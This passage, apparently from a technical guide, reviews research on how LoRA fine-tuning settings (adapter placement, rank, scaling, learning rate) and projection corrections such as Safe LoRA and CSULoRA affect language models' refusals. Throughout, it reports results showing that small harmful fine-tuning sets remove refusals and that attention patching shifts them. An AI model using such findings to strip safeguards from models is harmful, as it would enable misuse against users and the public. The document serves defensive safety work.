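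Attention was better than the MLP for recognizing harm in all 36 models, especially in the early layers, while the MLP contributed more to refusal in all 18 instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning increased the MLP's contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, but increased attention's contribution in only 12. It didn't systematically improve the ability to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, which the base models already had. It also moved the MLP's contribution toward the end of the model. The final quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the positive contribution in the base models and 64% in the instruction-tuned ones.

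The measurement may exaggerate the role of the late layers. It converts every layer's vectors to tokens using the model's final conversion step, so it can miss an early signal that only later layers turn into words. But this can't fully explain the result, because the same measurement attributed only about a quarter of the total to the final quarter of the layers in the base models.

Weng and colleagues then tested whether the two steps are connected. They ran each model on harmless prompts but replaced the vectors that attention added in selected layers with those from matching harmful prompts. This raised Gemma4-12B's refusals from 14 to 58 out of 100 harmless prompts. When they also reset the vectors added by the MLPs in selected later layers to their original values, refusals fell to 16. For Qwen3-8B, the three figures were 11, 39 and 14. Much of the effect of the changed attention therefore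 passed through the later MLPs.

A control experiment reset attention instead of the MLP in the same later layers of three models. Resetting the MLP removed 26.5% to 82.8% of the shift toward or away from refusal. Resetting attention removed 19.2% in one model and increased the shift in the other two.

Which MLP layers were reset mattered less than the type of module. In Gemma4-12B, resetting a random set of later MLP layers removed 73.5% of the shift toward refusal, compared with 82.3% for the selected layers. The pathway was also clearer in some models than in others. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3.5-9B refused 29 harmless prompts both before and after the change to attention, and 31 after the MLP reset.

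Training can also change which component matters most. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares three ways of training Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate example answers.
- Reasoning-augmented SFT adds a chain of reasoning to those examples.
- ORPO, a form of preference training, uses pairs of better and worse answers.

In Llama, the strongest effect after SFT came from an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention module) in layer 30, which suppressed refusal. After reasoning-augmented SFT, it came from the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs had the strongest effects under all three methods, but they didn't always promote refusal. After reasoning-augmented SFT, the MLP in layer 31 strongly suppressed it.

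The MLP is therefore a good first guess for where a model produces refusals, but a developer can't assume this for every model. Two models with the same architecture may use different components to refuse because their developers trained them differently.

### Task adapters

If the MLP produces refusals, it is a sensible place for a safety adapter but may be a risky one for a task adapter, because training on contracts or maths could change the weights that turn recognized harm into a refusal. This suggests putting task adapters on attention and leaving the MLP unchanged.

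But an unchanged MLP can still receive different inputs. Weng and colleagues gave Gemma4-12B harmful prompts and replaced the vectors from attention with those from matching harmless prompts, leaving the MLP weights unchanged. The model complied with 22 of 100 harmful requests instead of 4. An adapter on attention could have a similar effect if it makes the vectors that later layers receive for harmful requests more like those for harmless ones.

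Hsu and colleagues found that restricting adapters to attention layers does not reliably preserve refusals. Their adapters changed only the query and value matrices, yet training on 100 harmful examples removed nearly all of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals, and training on Alpaca also sharply raised its attack success rate. They did not run the same tests with MLP-only adapters, which could have done better or worse.

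In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) continued training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1 billion tokens of ordinary text in Traditional Chinese. In some runs, they trained attention and the MLP separately, without adapters, by freezing part of the model (keeping its weights fixed). They also trained LoRA adapters on the query and value matrices at two learning rates.

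The toxicity score comes from a classifier run on the model's responses to a Chinese translation of ToxiGen, a test for hateful text. A lower score is better. The table compares this score with the share of prompts in a separate Chinese set that the model answered in Chinese.

| Weights trained | Output in Chinese | Toxicity, Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 0.95% | 0.22 |
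| All | 83.50% | 5.74 |
| All except attention | 58.50% | 3.15 |
| Only the MLP in each layer | 58.60% | 3.39 |
| All except the MLP | 63.80% | 3.31 |
| Only attention in each layer | 61.95% | 3.27 |
| All except the first 10 layers | 89.20% | 7.12 |
| All except the last 10 layers | 76.25% | 4.69 |
| LoRA, lower learning rate | 28.85% | 0.79 |
| LoRA, higher learning rate | 90.85% | 7.97 |

Li and Lee found less toxicity when they trained only the MLP or only attention than when they trained everything, but which of the two they trained made almost no difference. Freezing attention is nearly the same as training only the MLP, since a layer contains little else, and those two runs scored 3.15 and 3.39. The two runs that trained attention but not the MLP scored 3.31 and 3.27, both between those scores. The comparison is not matched, because the MLP has about twice as many weights as attention,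 but training it caused no more harm.

The more often a training run led the model to answer in Chinese, the higher its toxicity score usually was, a pattern Li and Lee also noticed. The original chat model answered nearly all Chinese prompts in English and had almost no toxic output. On English prompts, no run scored above 0.08, while the base model scored 20.30. Much of the apparent loss of safety may therefore come from answering in a language where the original safety training had less effect.

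The experiment is therefore weak evidence about placement. It also measured toxic text rather than refusal, and a model can give detailed help with fraud without producing hateful text. Still, the results don't support the idea that leaving the MLP unchanged keeps a model safer than leaving attention unchanged.

The two placements also learned about equally well in this experiment. On a Chinese test covering many school and professional subjects, the model scored 33.3% after Li and Lee trained only attention and 33.4% after they trained only the MLP. Both scores were barely above the original model's 32.9%, so the test may not have been able to detect a difference between the placements. Other tasks could favor one placement, and a developer would then have to weigh better learning against any extra loss of refusals.

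None of these studies compares refusals after training attention-only and MLP-only adapters of the same size on the same task. The MLP's role in refusal is a reason to test MLP task adapters carefully, but it doesn't justify trusting attention adapters before a developer has made that comparison on their own model.

### Choosing a range of layers

Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared safety adapters on three blocks of 16 layers in their 48-layer model, using rank-1 adapters on the up matrices only, with the same number of trainable weights in each block. The middle block, layers 17 to 32, did as well as all 48 layers on maths and science and only slightly worse on coding. The early block, layers 5 to 20, and the late block, layers 25 to 40, gave noticeably worse trade-offs.

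The blocks overlap, and only layers 21 to 24 belong to the middle block alone, so the result doesn't identify a small set of safety layers. No block includes the last eight layers, which make up most of the final quarter, where Weng and colleagues found the largest MLP contributions to refusal. The poor result for the "late" block is therefore not evidence about the very end of the model.

The best layers for adding refusals may also differ from the layers that most increase the likelihood of refusal words. An adapter in the middle of the model changes the input to every later layer, so it can trigger MLPs near the end that already produce refusals. This would reconcile the two results, but neither study tested it directly.

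Luo and colleagues found that the best range of layers varied with the model. Their search repeatedly replaced smaller groups of layers and checked whether the model still gave safe answers to a few harmful questions. It selected layers 3 to 7 in the 32-layer Llama-2-7B and layers 12 to 16 in the 18-layer Gemma-2B. In the five Llama-2 models, replacing the same number of gate matrices in the middle layers gave a defense success rate about 1 to 9 percentage points lower than replacing those in the selected layers. Some advantage was likely because the search selected layers for their effect on safety, but the result is still a reason not to copy a layer range from one model to another.

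The findings on late MLPs suggest leaving task adapters out of the final quarter of the model, which means layers 25 to 32 in a 32-layer model. In the closest test, Li and Lee froze the last ten layers. Compared with training everything, this lowered toxicity on Chinese prompts from 5.74 to 4.69, but it also lowered the share of answers in Chinese from 83.50% to 76.25%, so the model may just have learned less. Freezing the first ten layers increased both figures.

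Leaving the late layers out of the adapter keeps their weights intact, but their inputs still change because the earlier layers do. Adapting only attention has the same weakness. A developer can still test this placement with only two training runs, one adapting all layers and one adapting the first three-quarters, and then compare refusals at the same task accuracy. The adapter on fewer layers needs a rank about a third higher to match the other's number of weights, so rank 8 on 32 layers would become roughly rank 11 on 24.

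## Choosing the rank, the scaling factor and the learning rate

The smallest rank r that learns the task is a sensible default, but a low rank doesn't protect refusals by itself. An adapter can make a large change to the model's weights in very few directions, and the scaling factor α and the learning rate affect how large that change becomes.

### What the rank limits

A rank-r adapter changes a weight matrix by (α/r)BA, which has at most r non-zero singular values, but the rank doesn't limit how large those values are. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, is a common measure of a matrix's overall size. A rank-1 update with a singular value of 10 has a norm of 10, more than three times the norm of a rank-8 update with eight singular values of 1, which is √8, or about 2.8.

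A rank-1 update can become the largest component of a weight matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues consider adding λvvᵀ to a weight matrix W, where v is a random vector and λ is larger than W's largest singular value. If W is large, v will be nearly orthogonal to all of W's singular vectors, so the sum should gain an intruder dimension.

Two adapters with the same nominal rank can also make quite different changes, because the rank only sets the maximum number of directions an update can use. Effective rank estimates how many it does use, based on how evenly its singular values are spread. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured it in RoBERTa after training the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With a LoRA rank of 768, the maximum for that model's matrices, the update had an effective rank above 100 when α was twice the rank, but below 50 when α was 8. Full fine-tuning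 gave more than 400.

### A rank sweep on a vision-language model

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma-3-4B, a Google model that accepts images and text, at six ranks from 8 to 256. The training data was 1,500 photographs of faces, each with a leading question about the person and an answer full of racial stereotypes. Every run made one pass through the data, with α equal to the rank r and a learning rate of 0.0002. The adapters covered all the linear layers in the vision and language parts of the model.

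The test used 250 questions about everyday photographs and 150 text-only questions on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, all unrelated to the training data. The model answered each question three times, and another model scored each answer for misalignment from 0 to 100. Gulati and Raval kept the worst of the three scores and averaged these across all questions.

The original model scored 1.37 on the image questions. After training, the reported score was 39.12 at rank 8, 70.71 at rank 128 and 71.38 at rank 256. Doubling the rank from 128 to 256 raised the score by only 0.67, which is less than the margin of error on either score.

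The text-only scores were much lower, at 1.19 for rank 8 and 41.19 for rank 128. A developer who tested the rank-8 model only on text would conclude that the training had done no harm, so a developer who fine-tunes on images needs to test with images. The images may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests used different questions. Every training example also included an image, which makes the image test closer to the conditions in which the model learned the bad behavior.

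The score of 39.12 for rank 8 may be wrong. Gulati and Raval report the same score and margin of error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a different experiment in which only 10% of the training examples were harmful and the default rank was 128. Two experiments are unlikely to match this closely, so one of the figures is probably a copying error, though it isn't clear from the paper which one. The upward trend doesn't depend on this figure alone, because it also appears in the text-only scores, and in the image scores when Gulati and Raval average the three answers instead of taking the worst.

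Counting only the worst of three answers makes the damage look larger. At rank 128, this gives an image score of 70.71, compared with 55.23 for the average. The experiment also covers only one model, so its results may not carry over to others.

A bigger problem for our purposes is that the score measures misalignment rather than lost refusal. The test questions were ordinary, so the model had little to refuse, and the score mostly reflects harmful or biased content that the model produced without being asked for it. The judge may also have counted broken answers as misaligned. In one example, the rank-128 model described a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture, and the judge gave the answer a misalignment score of 95.

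The training data also limits what the result shows. Gulati and Raval expected higher ranks to learn the data better, and because the data was harmful, better learning meant worse behavior. A developer with harmless data wants the model to learn it well. The sweep is therefore good evidence that a low rank can slow the learning of harmful material, but weak evidence that it preserves refusals during ordinary fine-tuning.

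### Why rank 1 can be enough to teach refusal

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also varied the rank of the safety adapters on their 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Rank 1, which changes each matrix along a single direction, was enough to teach the model to refuse. It gave the best trade-off between safety and reasoning on the competition maths problems, and close to the best on the science questions.

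The model has 48 layers with three adapted MLP matrices in each, so a rank-1 adapter changes 144 matrices, each in its own direction. "Rank 1" refers to the change to each matrix, so it doesn't mean that refusal depends on one direction in the whole model.

Their linear model of fine-tuning helps explain why such a low rank can work. If the new task has a stable rank of d′, then

loss on the new task ≥ C × (1 − r/d′)

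as long as r is no larger than d′. As before, C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. A task with a d′ of 40 would leave a rank-8 adapter with at least 80% of that loss. A task with a d′ of 1 has no such barrier, even at rank 1. Refusal may be close to this second case, because the model can give much the same short answer to very different harmful requests.

This would also reconcile the results for safety adapters with the vision-language sweep. A low rank limits only behaviors that need more directions than it allows. Refusing may need only one or a few directions, while producing stereotyped answers about all sorts of pictures may need many, in which case a small adapter would learn that behavior less completely.

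But a low rank does not protect against harmful data. Hsu and colleagues removed Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals with adapters of rank 8, so lowering the rank from 64 to 8 is unlikely to stop the same attack.

A low rank may still help when the training data is harmless. In the linear model, directions that the new task doesn't need can erase part of the old behavior. Xue and Mirzasoleiman simulated an old task with a stable rank of 15.5 and found that LoRA did well on both tasks only within a narrow range of ranks. A rank slightly higher than necessary sharply increased the loss on the old task. This is a theoretical reason to choose the smallest rank that learns the new task.

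### How α and the learning rate change the update

Comparisons between ranks are hard to interpret because the settings interact. B starts at zero, and only B changes in the first training step. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or one of its variants, which rescale the gradients so that each weight in B initially moves by about the learning rate, η. Each of the adapter's r directions lowers the loss a little, so their combined effect grows roughly in proportion to r, but the multiplier α/r cancels this growth. The first step therefore lowers the loss by an amount roughly proportional to α × η, whatever the rank.

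The approximation gets worse as training goes on and A starts to change as well. It is still useful for comparing experiments, and Shuttleworth and colleagues call α × η the "total learning rate" of LoRA. The three rank comparisons above handled it differently:

| Experiment | Ranks | α/r | Learning rate (η) | α × η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language sweep | 8 to 256 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0016 to 0.0512 |
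| Safety adapters | 1 and higher | 16 at rank 1, lower at higher ranks | 0.00005 | 0.0008 |
| RoBERTa, main runs | 1 to 64 | 2 | 0.0012 at rank 1, about 0.00002 at rank 64 | 0.0024 |

In the vision-language sweep, α × η was 32 times as large at rank 256 as at rank 8. The higher-rank adapters had more directions, but they probably also learned faster from the start, and every run had the same number of steps. The sweep therefore shows the effect of raising r and α together, which is common practice, but not how much of the extra misalignment came from the additional directions.

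The safety adapters all used an α of 16, so the multiplier was 16 at rank 1 and would be 4 at rank 4. This doesn't weaken the finding that rank 1 is enough, but it makes it harder to conclude that rank 1 is better than higher ranks, since a higher-rank adapter might have done as well with a different α.

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on one task after another, keeping both α/r and α × η fixed across ranks. The learning rate η therefore had to be 64 times as high at rank 1 as at rank 64. The lowest ranks forgot the most, and their higher learning rates may be part of the reason. When the rank changes, α/r, η and α × η can't all stay fixed, so a developer has to choose which one to let vary.

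Lowering α doesn't necessarily reduce forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues repeated their RoBERTa experiments with α fixed at 8. At rank 64 this gives a multiplier of 0.125, compared with 2 in the main runs. The high-rank models still had more intruder dimensions and forgot more of both the original training text and the earlier tasks. Training can make up for a small multiplier by making B and A larger, so the multiplier alone doesn't determine the size of the final update.

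Shuttleworth and colleagues describe the two sets of models as equivalent in accuracy, which is only roughly true. At rank 64, the models with an α of 8 were 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate on two commonsense tasks and almost 3 points less accurate on fact-checking. Because the differences go both ways, they probably don't explain the extra forgetting. The results support setting α to 2r at high ranks, but they concern general forgetting in a small classifier, and the effect on refusals could differ.

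The evidence on the learning rate is more consistent. Higher rates made RoBERTa forget more without making it more accurate, and the forgetting kept growing after accuracy stopped improving. At very low rates, though, the models learned slowly and had difficulty reaching the best accuracy.

Hsu and colleagues saw a similar effect on refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused much less often only after training at higher learning rates, both on Alpaca and on the harmful examples that had undone Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals at a low rate. Llama-3 had a slightly higher attack success rate (ASR) than Llama-2 before training, so a model's starting ASR is a poor guide to how easily it will lose its refusals.

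Llama-3 lost its refusals at a learning rate of 0.001, which isn't unusual for LoRA. Shuttleworth and colleagues note that the tutorials for PEFT, the most popular LoRA library, use rates of 0.001 or higher. A developer who copies a tutorial could therefore be training at a rate that has removed refusals before, though that experiment used harmful data.

The number of training steps also matters. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2 for five epochs with a batch size of 5, or one step per training example. That meant about 1,000 steps on the dialogue summaries and about 50,000 on Alpaca. Training on Alpaca raised the ASR far more at the same learning rate. The datasets also differ in content, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the number of steps. But a learning rate that is safe for a small dataset may be unsafe for one 50 times larger.

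### Rank comparisons on harmless data

Few of the experiments covered so far can show how rank affects refusals when the fine-tuning data is harmless. Hsu and colleagues used only rank 8, and Taraghi and colleagues used only rank 4 for LoRA.

*SaLoRA* (2025), which proposes a way to preserve safety during LoRA training, tests ordinary LoRA at ranks 16 and 32 on several chat models. Before fine-tuning, their harmful response rates ranged from 0% to 47.8%. The paper concludes that LoRA and two of its variants weaken safety even when the training data contains nothing harmful, so rank 16 is not low enough to be safe by default. But two ranks so close together can't establish a trend, and ranks well below 16 are useful for many tasks.

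*SPQR* (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning damaged the safety of image generators more as the rank rose from 4 to 16. This agrees with the vision-language sweep, but language models and image generators refuse in very different ways.

Small differences between ranks may also be noise. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on harmless question-answering datasets, the harmfulness scores fluctuated widely on two of them, far outside the range on the others. A single run at each rank could therefore easily put the ranks in the wrong order.

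Higher-rank adapters also tend to learn more, as Biderman and colleagues found on code. If a higher-rank adapter loses more refusals than a lower-rank one after the same number of epochs, the cause might be the extra directions or that the model has learned more. To separate the two, a developer has to compare refusals at equal task accuracy.

### A procedure for choosing the settings

The evidence supports starting small and increasing the rank only when the task requires it. A developer can do this in five steps:

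1. Set a target for the task before training, such as 60% accuracy on examples kept out of the training data. Without a target, it is tempting to keep raising the rank for small gains.
2. Train adapters at several ranks, such as 4, 8, 16 and 32, with the same placement, data, α/r and learning rate. If α is 2r, the four values of α are 8, 16, 32 and 64.
3. Save checkpoints often, and for each rank find the first one that reaches the target. At a fixed α/r, higher ranks will probably learn faster, so comparing them after the same number of epochs would be unfair to them.
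4. Choose the smallest rank that reaches the target, then measure refusals at that checkpoint and at the matching checkpoint for the next rank up.
5. At the chosen rank, try a half and a quarter of the learning rate. Keep the lower rate if the model still reaches the target and retains more refusals.

Suppose rank 4 never gets past 55% accuracy, rank 8 reaches 60% after two epochs and rank 16 reaches 60% after one. The developer would choose rank 8 and check it against rank 16. If the rank-16 model refuses harmful prompts clearly more often at the same accuracy, it is the better choice. A possible reason for the difference is that the smaller adapter needed a larger change in each direction to learn the same task. The developer should repeat both runs with different random seeds before trusting a small difference.

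Raising the learning rate until the rank-4 adapter reaches 60% would be a mistake, because the smaller adapter might then do more damage than a larger one. Higher learning rates have caused more forgetting and more loss of refusals at the same rank.

It also helps to record the Frobenius norm of (α/r)BA for each adapted matrix, which takes little time and needs no test prompts. If two adapters reach the same accuracy but one changes the weights much more, the developer has a reason to test that adapter more thoroughly. The norm can't replace a refusal test, because a small change in the wrong direction can do more harm than a large change in another direction.

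## Correcting a finished adapter by projection

Several methods edit a finished adapter's weights directly, so a developer whose adapter has weakened a model's refusals doesn't have to train it again. The earliest one covered here, Safe LoRA, needs no extra data or training. It compares each update with the change that alignment training made to the same matrix, then replaces the updates that fit that change worst. In the paper's own tests on Llama-2, Safe LoRA restored most refusals with little loss in task performance. But according to its formulas, it can also make an update much smaller, which could restore refusals by itself. The results therefore don't prove that it separates the safe part of an update from the harmful part.

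### Safe LoRA step by step

The method needs the weights of the aligned model that the developer fine-tuned and of an unaligned version of that model. Hsu and colleagues normally use the base model as the unaligned version, and for most open-weight models a developer can download both. They also tried a chat model whose refusals they had removed with a few harmful examples, and the results were very close.

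The correction treats each adapted matrix separately:

1. Subtract the base model's matrix from the aligned model's matrix. The result is the alignment difference V.
2. Build a square matrix C from V, using one of the two formulas below.
3. Multiply the adapter's update ΔW = (α/r)BA by C to get CΔW.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers.
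5. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave the update alone.

The similarity in step 4 is

⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖)

where ⟨X, Y⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖X‖ is the Frobenius norm. Instead of setting a threshold, a developer can decide how many matrices to correct and choose those with the lowest similarity.

The exact version of C is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, the standard projection onto the columns of V. Inverting a large matrix is slow, so Hsu and colleagues also propose a faster version, VVᵀ/‖V‖, which they use for their main results. On an H100 GPU, computing C took 2.17 seconds with the exact formula and 0.0086 seconds with the faster one.

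The corrected adapter has the same shape as the original. Because C(BA) equals (CB)A, the developer can replace B with CB and leave A unchanged, and the new update still has a rank of at most r. Changing only B restricts the adapter's possible outputs, but not which inputs it responds to.

### A worked example

Let V be diag(2, 0), the 2-by-2 matrix with 2 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so alignment training changed only the first output of the weight matrix. Suppose the adapter's update is diag(0.1, 0.4), which mostly changes the second output.

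VVᵀ is diag(4, 0) and ‖V‖ is 2, so the fast version of C is diag(2, 0). Multiplying the update by C gives diag(0.2, 0). The products of matching entries in the update and this result sum to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.02. The two norms are √(0.1² + 0.4²), or about 0.412, and 0.2, so the similarity is 0.02 / (0.412 × 0.2), or about 0.24.

With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA replaces the update with diag(0.2, 0). The entry of 0.4 becomes 0 because alignment training never changed that output. If that entry held what the adapter had learned about summarizing dialogues, the adapter loses that skill. The entry of 0.1 doubles, which an orthogonal projection would never do.

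### What the formulas do

The exact version has a surprising property. If V is square and invertible, then

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = VV⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹Vᵀ = I

so C is the identity matrix and CΔW equals ΔW. Every update then has a similarity of 1, and the correction changes nothing. The columns of an invertible matrix span the whole space, so no part of the update lies outside them.

This is the normal case for Llama-2-7B, because its query and value matrices are square and the difference between two large trained square matrices is almost always invertible. For a matrix with more columns than rows, such as the value matrix in Llama-3-8B, VᵀV has no inverse, so the formula doesn't apply as written. The exact version works as intended on matrices with more rows than columns, such as the MLP's up matrix, but Hsu and colleagues didn't adapt those.

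Even so, they report that the exact version reduced the harmfulness score of Llama-2-7B-Chat, after training on 100 harmful examples, from 4.66 to 1.18 out of 5. The identity matrix couldn't have caused that drop, so they must have computed a different matrix. Perhaps V was not invertible and their code handled this in some other way, or perhaps some of V's singular values were so small that rounding errors distorted the inverse. Without knowing which, we can't treat this result as evidence for projection onto the columns of V.

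The fast version does change the update, but it isn't a projection. In terms of V's singular values σᵢ and output directions uᵢ,

C = (σ₁²/‖V‖)u₁u₁ᵀ + (σ₂²/‖V‖)u₂u₂ᵀ + …

A true projection multiplies the part of an update along each direction by either 1 or 0. The fast version multiplies that part by σᵢ²/‖V‖, which gives more weight to the directions that alignment training changed most but also rescales them.

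The amount of rescaling depends on the size of V. If V in the example were diag(0.2, 0) instead of diag(2, 0), C would be diag(0.2, 0) and the corrected update would be diag(0.02, 0), a tenth as large as before. The similarity would still be 0.24, so two updates with the same score can receive very different corrections.

No multiplier can be larger than σ₁, because ‖V‖ is at least σ₁. If alignment training changed a matrix only slightly, so that σ₁ is below 1, the fast version shrinks every part of the update. As an extreme case, suppose all 4,096 singular values of V are 0.5. Then ‖V‖ is 0.5 × 64 = 32 and every multiplier is 0.25/32, or 1/128. The correction would leave the update's direction unchanged and remove more than 99% of its size. In real alignment differences the singular values vary more, but many small ones still add to ‖V‖ and lower the multipliers.

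Shrinking an update far enough restores refusals, since an update of zero leaves the original model. Some of Safe LoRA's benefit may therefore come from making updates smaller. A developer can test this by scaling each selected update by a constant so that its norm matches that of CΔW. If refusals return just as fully, the directions in V aren't needed. Hsu and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

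Reversing an update's sign also leaves its similarity unchanged, so the similarity doesn't show whether the update strengthens alignment or undoes it. For example, adding a rank-1 adapter with update −σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ to the aligned model cancels the largest single piece of what alignment training changed in that matrix. C only rescales this update, so its similarity is 1 and Safe LoRA leaves it alone. The method therefore relies on harmful fine-tuning moving weights in directions unrelated to V, rather than backwards along V. A later section examines whether V represents safety.

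### Results on Llama-2

Hsu and colleagues adapted 64 matrices in Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose attack success rate (ASR) was 3.03% before fine-tuning.

| Training data | ASR, LoRA | ASR, Safe LoRA | Quality, LoRA | Quality, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.76% | 3.03% | MT-Bench 4.54 | MT-Bench 6.34 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.45% | 8.79% | Rouge-1 50.66% | Rouge-1 49.79% |
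| Dialogue summaries only | 9.70% | 3.94% | Rouge-1 49.57% | Rouge-1 50.96% |
| Alpaca | 86.67% | 6.67% | MT-Bench 5.06 | MT-Bench 5.62 |

Rouge-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The original model scored 34% on it, and 6.31 on MT-Bench.

For the run on harmful examples alone, Hsu and colleagues replaced all 64 updates. The corrected model scored almost the same as the original on every measure, including harmfulness (1.055, compared with 1.058). We would expect the same result if the correction had removed nearly the whole update. The training data contained no useful task, so deleting the adapter would have worked as well. Applying the correction to a fully fine-tuned model also brought the ASR back to exactly 3.03% and MT-Bench back to 6.40, which is again consistent with removing nearly the whole update.

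The mixed data is a harder test because the adapter has learned something worth keeping. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA replaced only seven of the 64 updates, and the ASR fell by more than four-fifths while Rouge-1 fell by less than one point. The other 57 updates were therefore unnecessary for the harmful behavior, or at least couldn't sustain it on their own. The experiment doesn't show that low similarity is a good way to find the seven, because Hsu and colleagues didn't try replacing seven updates at random.

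The third row of the table matters most for a developer with harmless data. Replacing seven updates brought the ASR close to its original level, and the summaries didn't get worse. But the number seven came from the run with harmful examples, so a developer with only harmless data would need another way to choose how many updates to replace.

On Alpaca, ASR dropped sharply and the harmfulness score dropped less, from 2.25 to 1.09. The MT-Bench score improved but stayed below the original model's. The paper's comparison of the fast and exact versions gives different Alpaca figures for the fast version, with a harmfulness score of 1.05 and an MT-Bench score of 6.35. The two sets may come from different thresholds.

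Safe LoRA also did far better on Alpaca than adding safety examples to the training data, which left the ASR at 80%. But only about ten safety examples were added to 50,000 others. The result shows that ten are too few for a dataset of that size, but it is little evidence of how Safe LoRA compares with adding a reasonable number.

Results also varied between runs. In an experiment that varied the share of harmful data, Hsu and colleagues again trained Llama-2 on summaries with about 10% harmful examples. The ASR was 18.18% without correction and 12% with it, a much smaller gain than in the main experiment. With 30% harmful examples, they replaced 18 updates instead of seven, and the ASR fell from 66.67% to 8.79%. With 50%, they replaced 34, and it fell from 80.91% to 10.30%. A developer who doesn't know how contaminated the data is would have to test the model to find the right number of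 updates to replace.

### Weaker results on Llama-3 and Gemma

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Safe LoRA replaced about 35% of the updates, compared with 11% on Llama-2. For the mixture of summaries and harmful examples, Safe LoRA lowered the ASR from 20.61% to 10.30%, with almost no loss in Rouge-1. Adding about ten safety examples to the training data instead gave a slightly lower ASR of 8.48% and summaries that were nearly as good.

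When the model was trained only on summaries, the correction was hardly worth making. It lowered the ASR from 7.27% to 6.97%, a difference of one prompt out of 330, while Rouge-1 fell from 49.04% to 47.64%. When the model was trained only on harmful examples, the correction lowered the ASR from 94.85% to 6.36%. But the corrected model's MT-Bench score of 5.05 was again close to the original model's 5.18, which would also be expected if the correction had removed most of the adapter.

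Hsu and colleagues suggest that Llama-3 is less strongly aligned than Llama-2, which would make V less useful. That explanation doesn't fit their results for Gemma, which started with a lower ASR than either Llama model. Training Gemma on the mixture raised its ASR from 2.12% to 93.33%, and Safe LoRA brought it down only to 32.42%. The correction also lowered Gemma's Rouge-1 score by about 3.5 points, a larger drop than for either Llama model. A developer can't assume that a setting that worked on one model will restore another model's refusals.

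### Shrinking parts of the update: CSULoRA

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) still uses the alignment difference V, but its correction accounts for the adapter's inputs as well as its outputs. It also shrinks the parts outside the chosen subspace instead of deleting them.

It takes the singular value decomposition of V and keeps enough leading directions for their squared singular values to make up 95% of the total. The output directions give a projection matrix P_L, and the input directions give another, P_R. Because this leaves out the weakest directions, P_L is not the identity matrix even when V is invertible, which avoids the problem with Safe LoRA's exact version.

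The two projections split the update into four blocks that add up to ΔW:

- P_LΔWP_R has both its inputs and its outputs inside the subspaces.
- P_LΔW(I − P_R) has only its outputs inside.
- (I − P_L)ΔWP_R has only its inputs inside.
- (I − P_L)ΔW(I − P_R) has neither inside.

The method keeps the block with both inside and shrinks the other three. To decide by how much, it looks for a new update X that stays close to ΔW but has little weight in those three blocks. It minimizes

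½‖X − ΔW‖² + ½ Σ λ_b‖X_b‖²

where the sum covers the three blocks, X_b is the part of X in block b, and λ_b is the penalty for that block. The blocks are at right angles to one another, so the method can solve for each one separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives X_b − ΔW_b + λ_bX_b = 0, and therefore

X_b = ΔW_b / (1 + λ_b)

The penalty depends on how large a block is compared with the block that the method keeps. If E_b is the squared norm of block b, E_in is the squared norm of the kept block and E_total is the squared norm of the whole update, then

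λ_b = E_b / (E_in + 0.05 × E_total)

In the earlier example, V is diag(2, 0), so both projection matrices are diag(1, 0). The method keeps diag(0.1, 0) unchanged, which has a squared norm of 0.01. The remainder, diag(0, 0.4), lies outside both subspaces and has a squared norm of 0.16. Its penalty is 0.16 / (0.01 + 0.05 × 0.17), or about 8.6, so the method divides the remainder by 9.6. The corrected update is about diag(0.1, 0.04), compared with diag(0.2, 0) under Safe LoRA.

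The penalty cannot exceed 20, because E_b can't be larger than E_total, so each block keeps at least 1/21 of its size, or about 5%. A block that is small to begin with keeps nearly all of its size. The rule treats a large component outside the subspaces as dangerous and a small one as safe, even though a small component could do more harm. Like Safe LoRA, it also ignores sign. An update that reverses the main changes from alignment lies inside both subspaces, so the rule leaves it unchanged.

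Shrinking the blocks by different amounts can raise the rank of the update to as much as 2r. To fit the result back into the original adapter, the method takes its singular value decomposition and keeps the r largest singular values. It multiplies the output directions by the square roots of these values to form the new B, and scales the input directions the same way to form the new A. The developer can then use the corrected adapter exactly like the old one.

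CSULoRA applies this rule to every adapted matrix, so it needs no similarity threshold. This is a practical advantage because thresholds don't transfer well. When Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tried Safe LoRA with a threshold of 0.35, it replaced very few updates and made almost no difference, so they used 0.5 instead. The similarity depends on V as well as on the adapter. If V has many singular values of similar size, C is close to a multiple of the identity and every update scores near 1, regardless of its effect on the model. CSULoRA still relies on two chosen constants, the 95% cutoff and the factor of 0.05.

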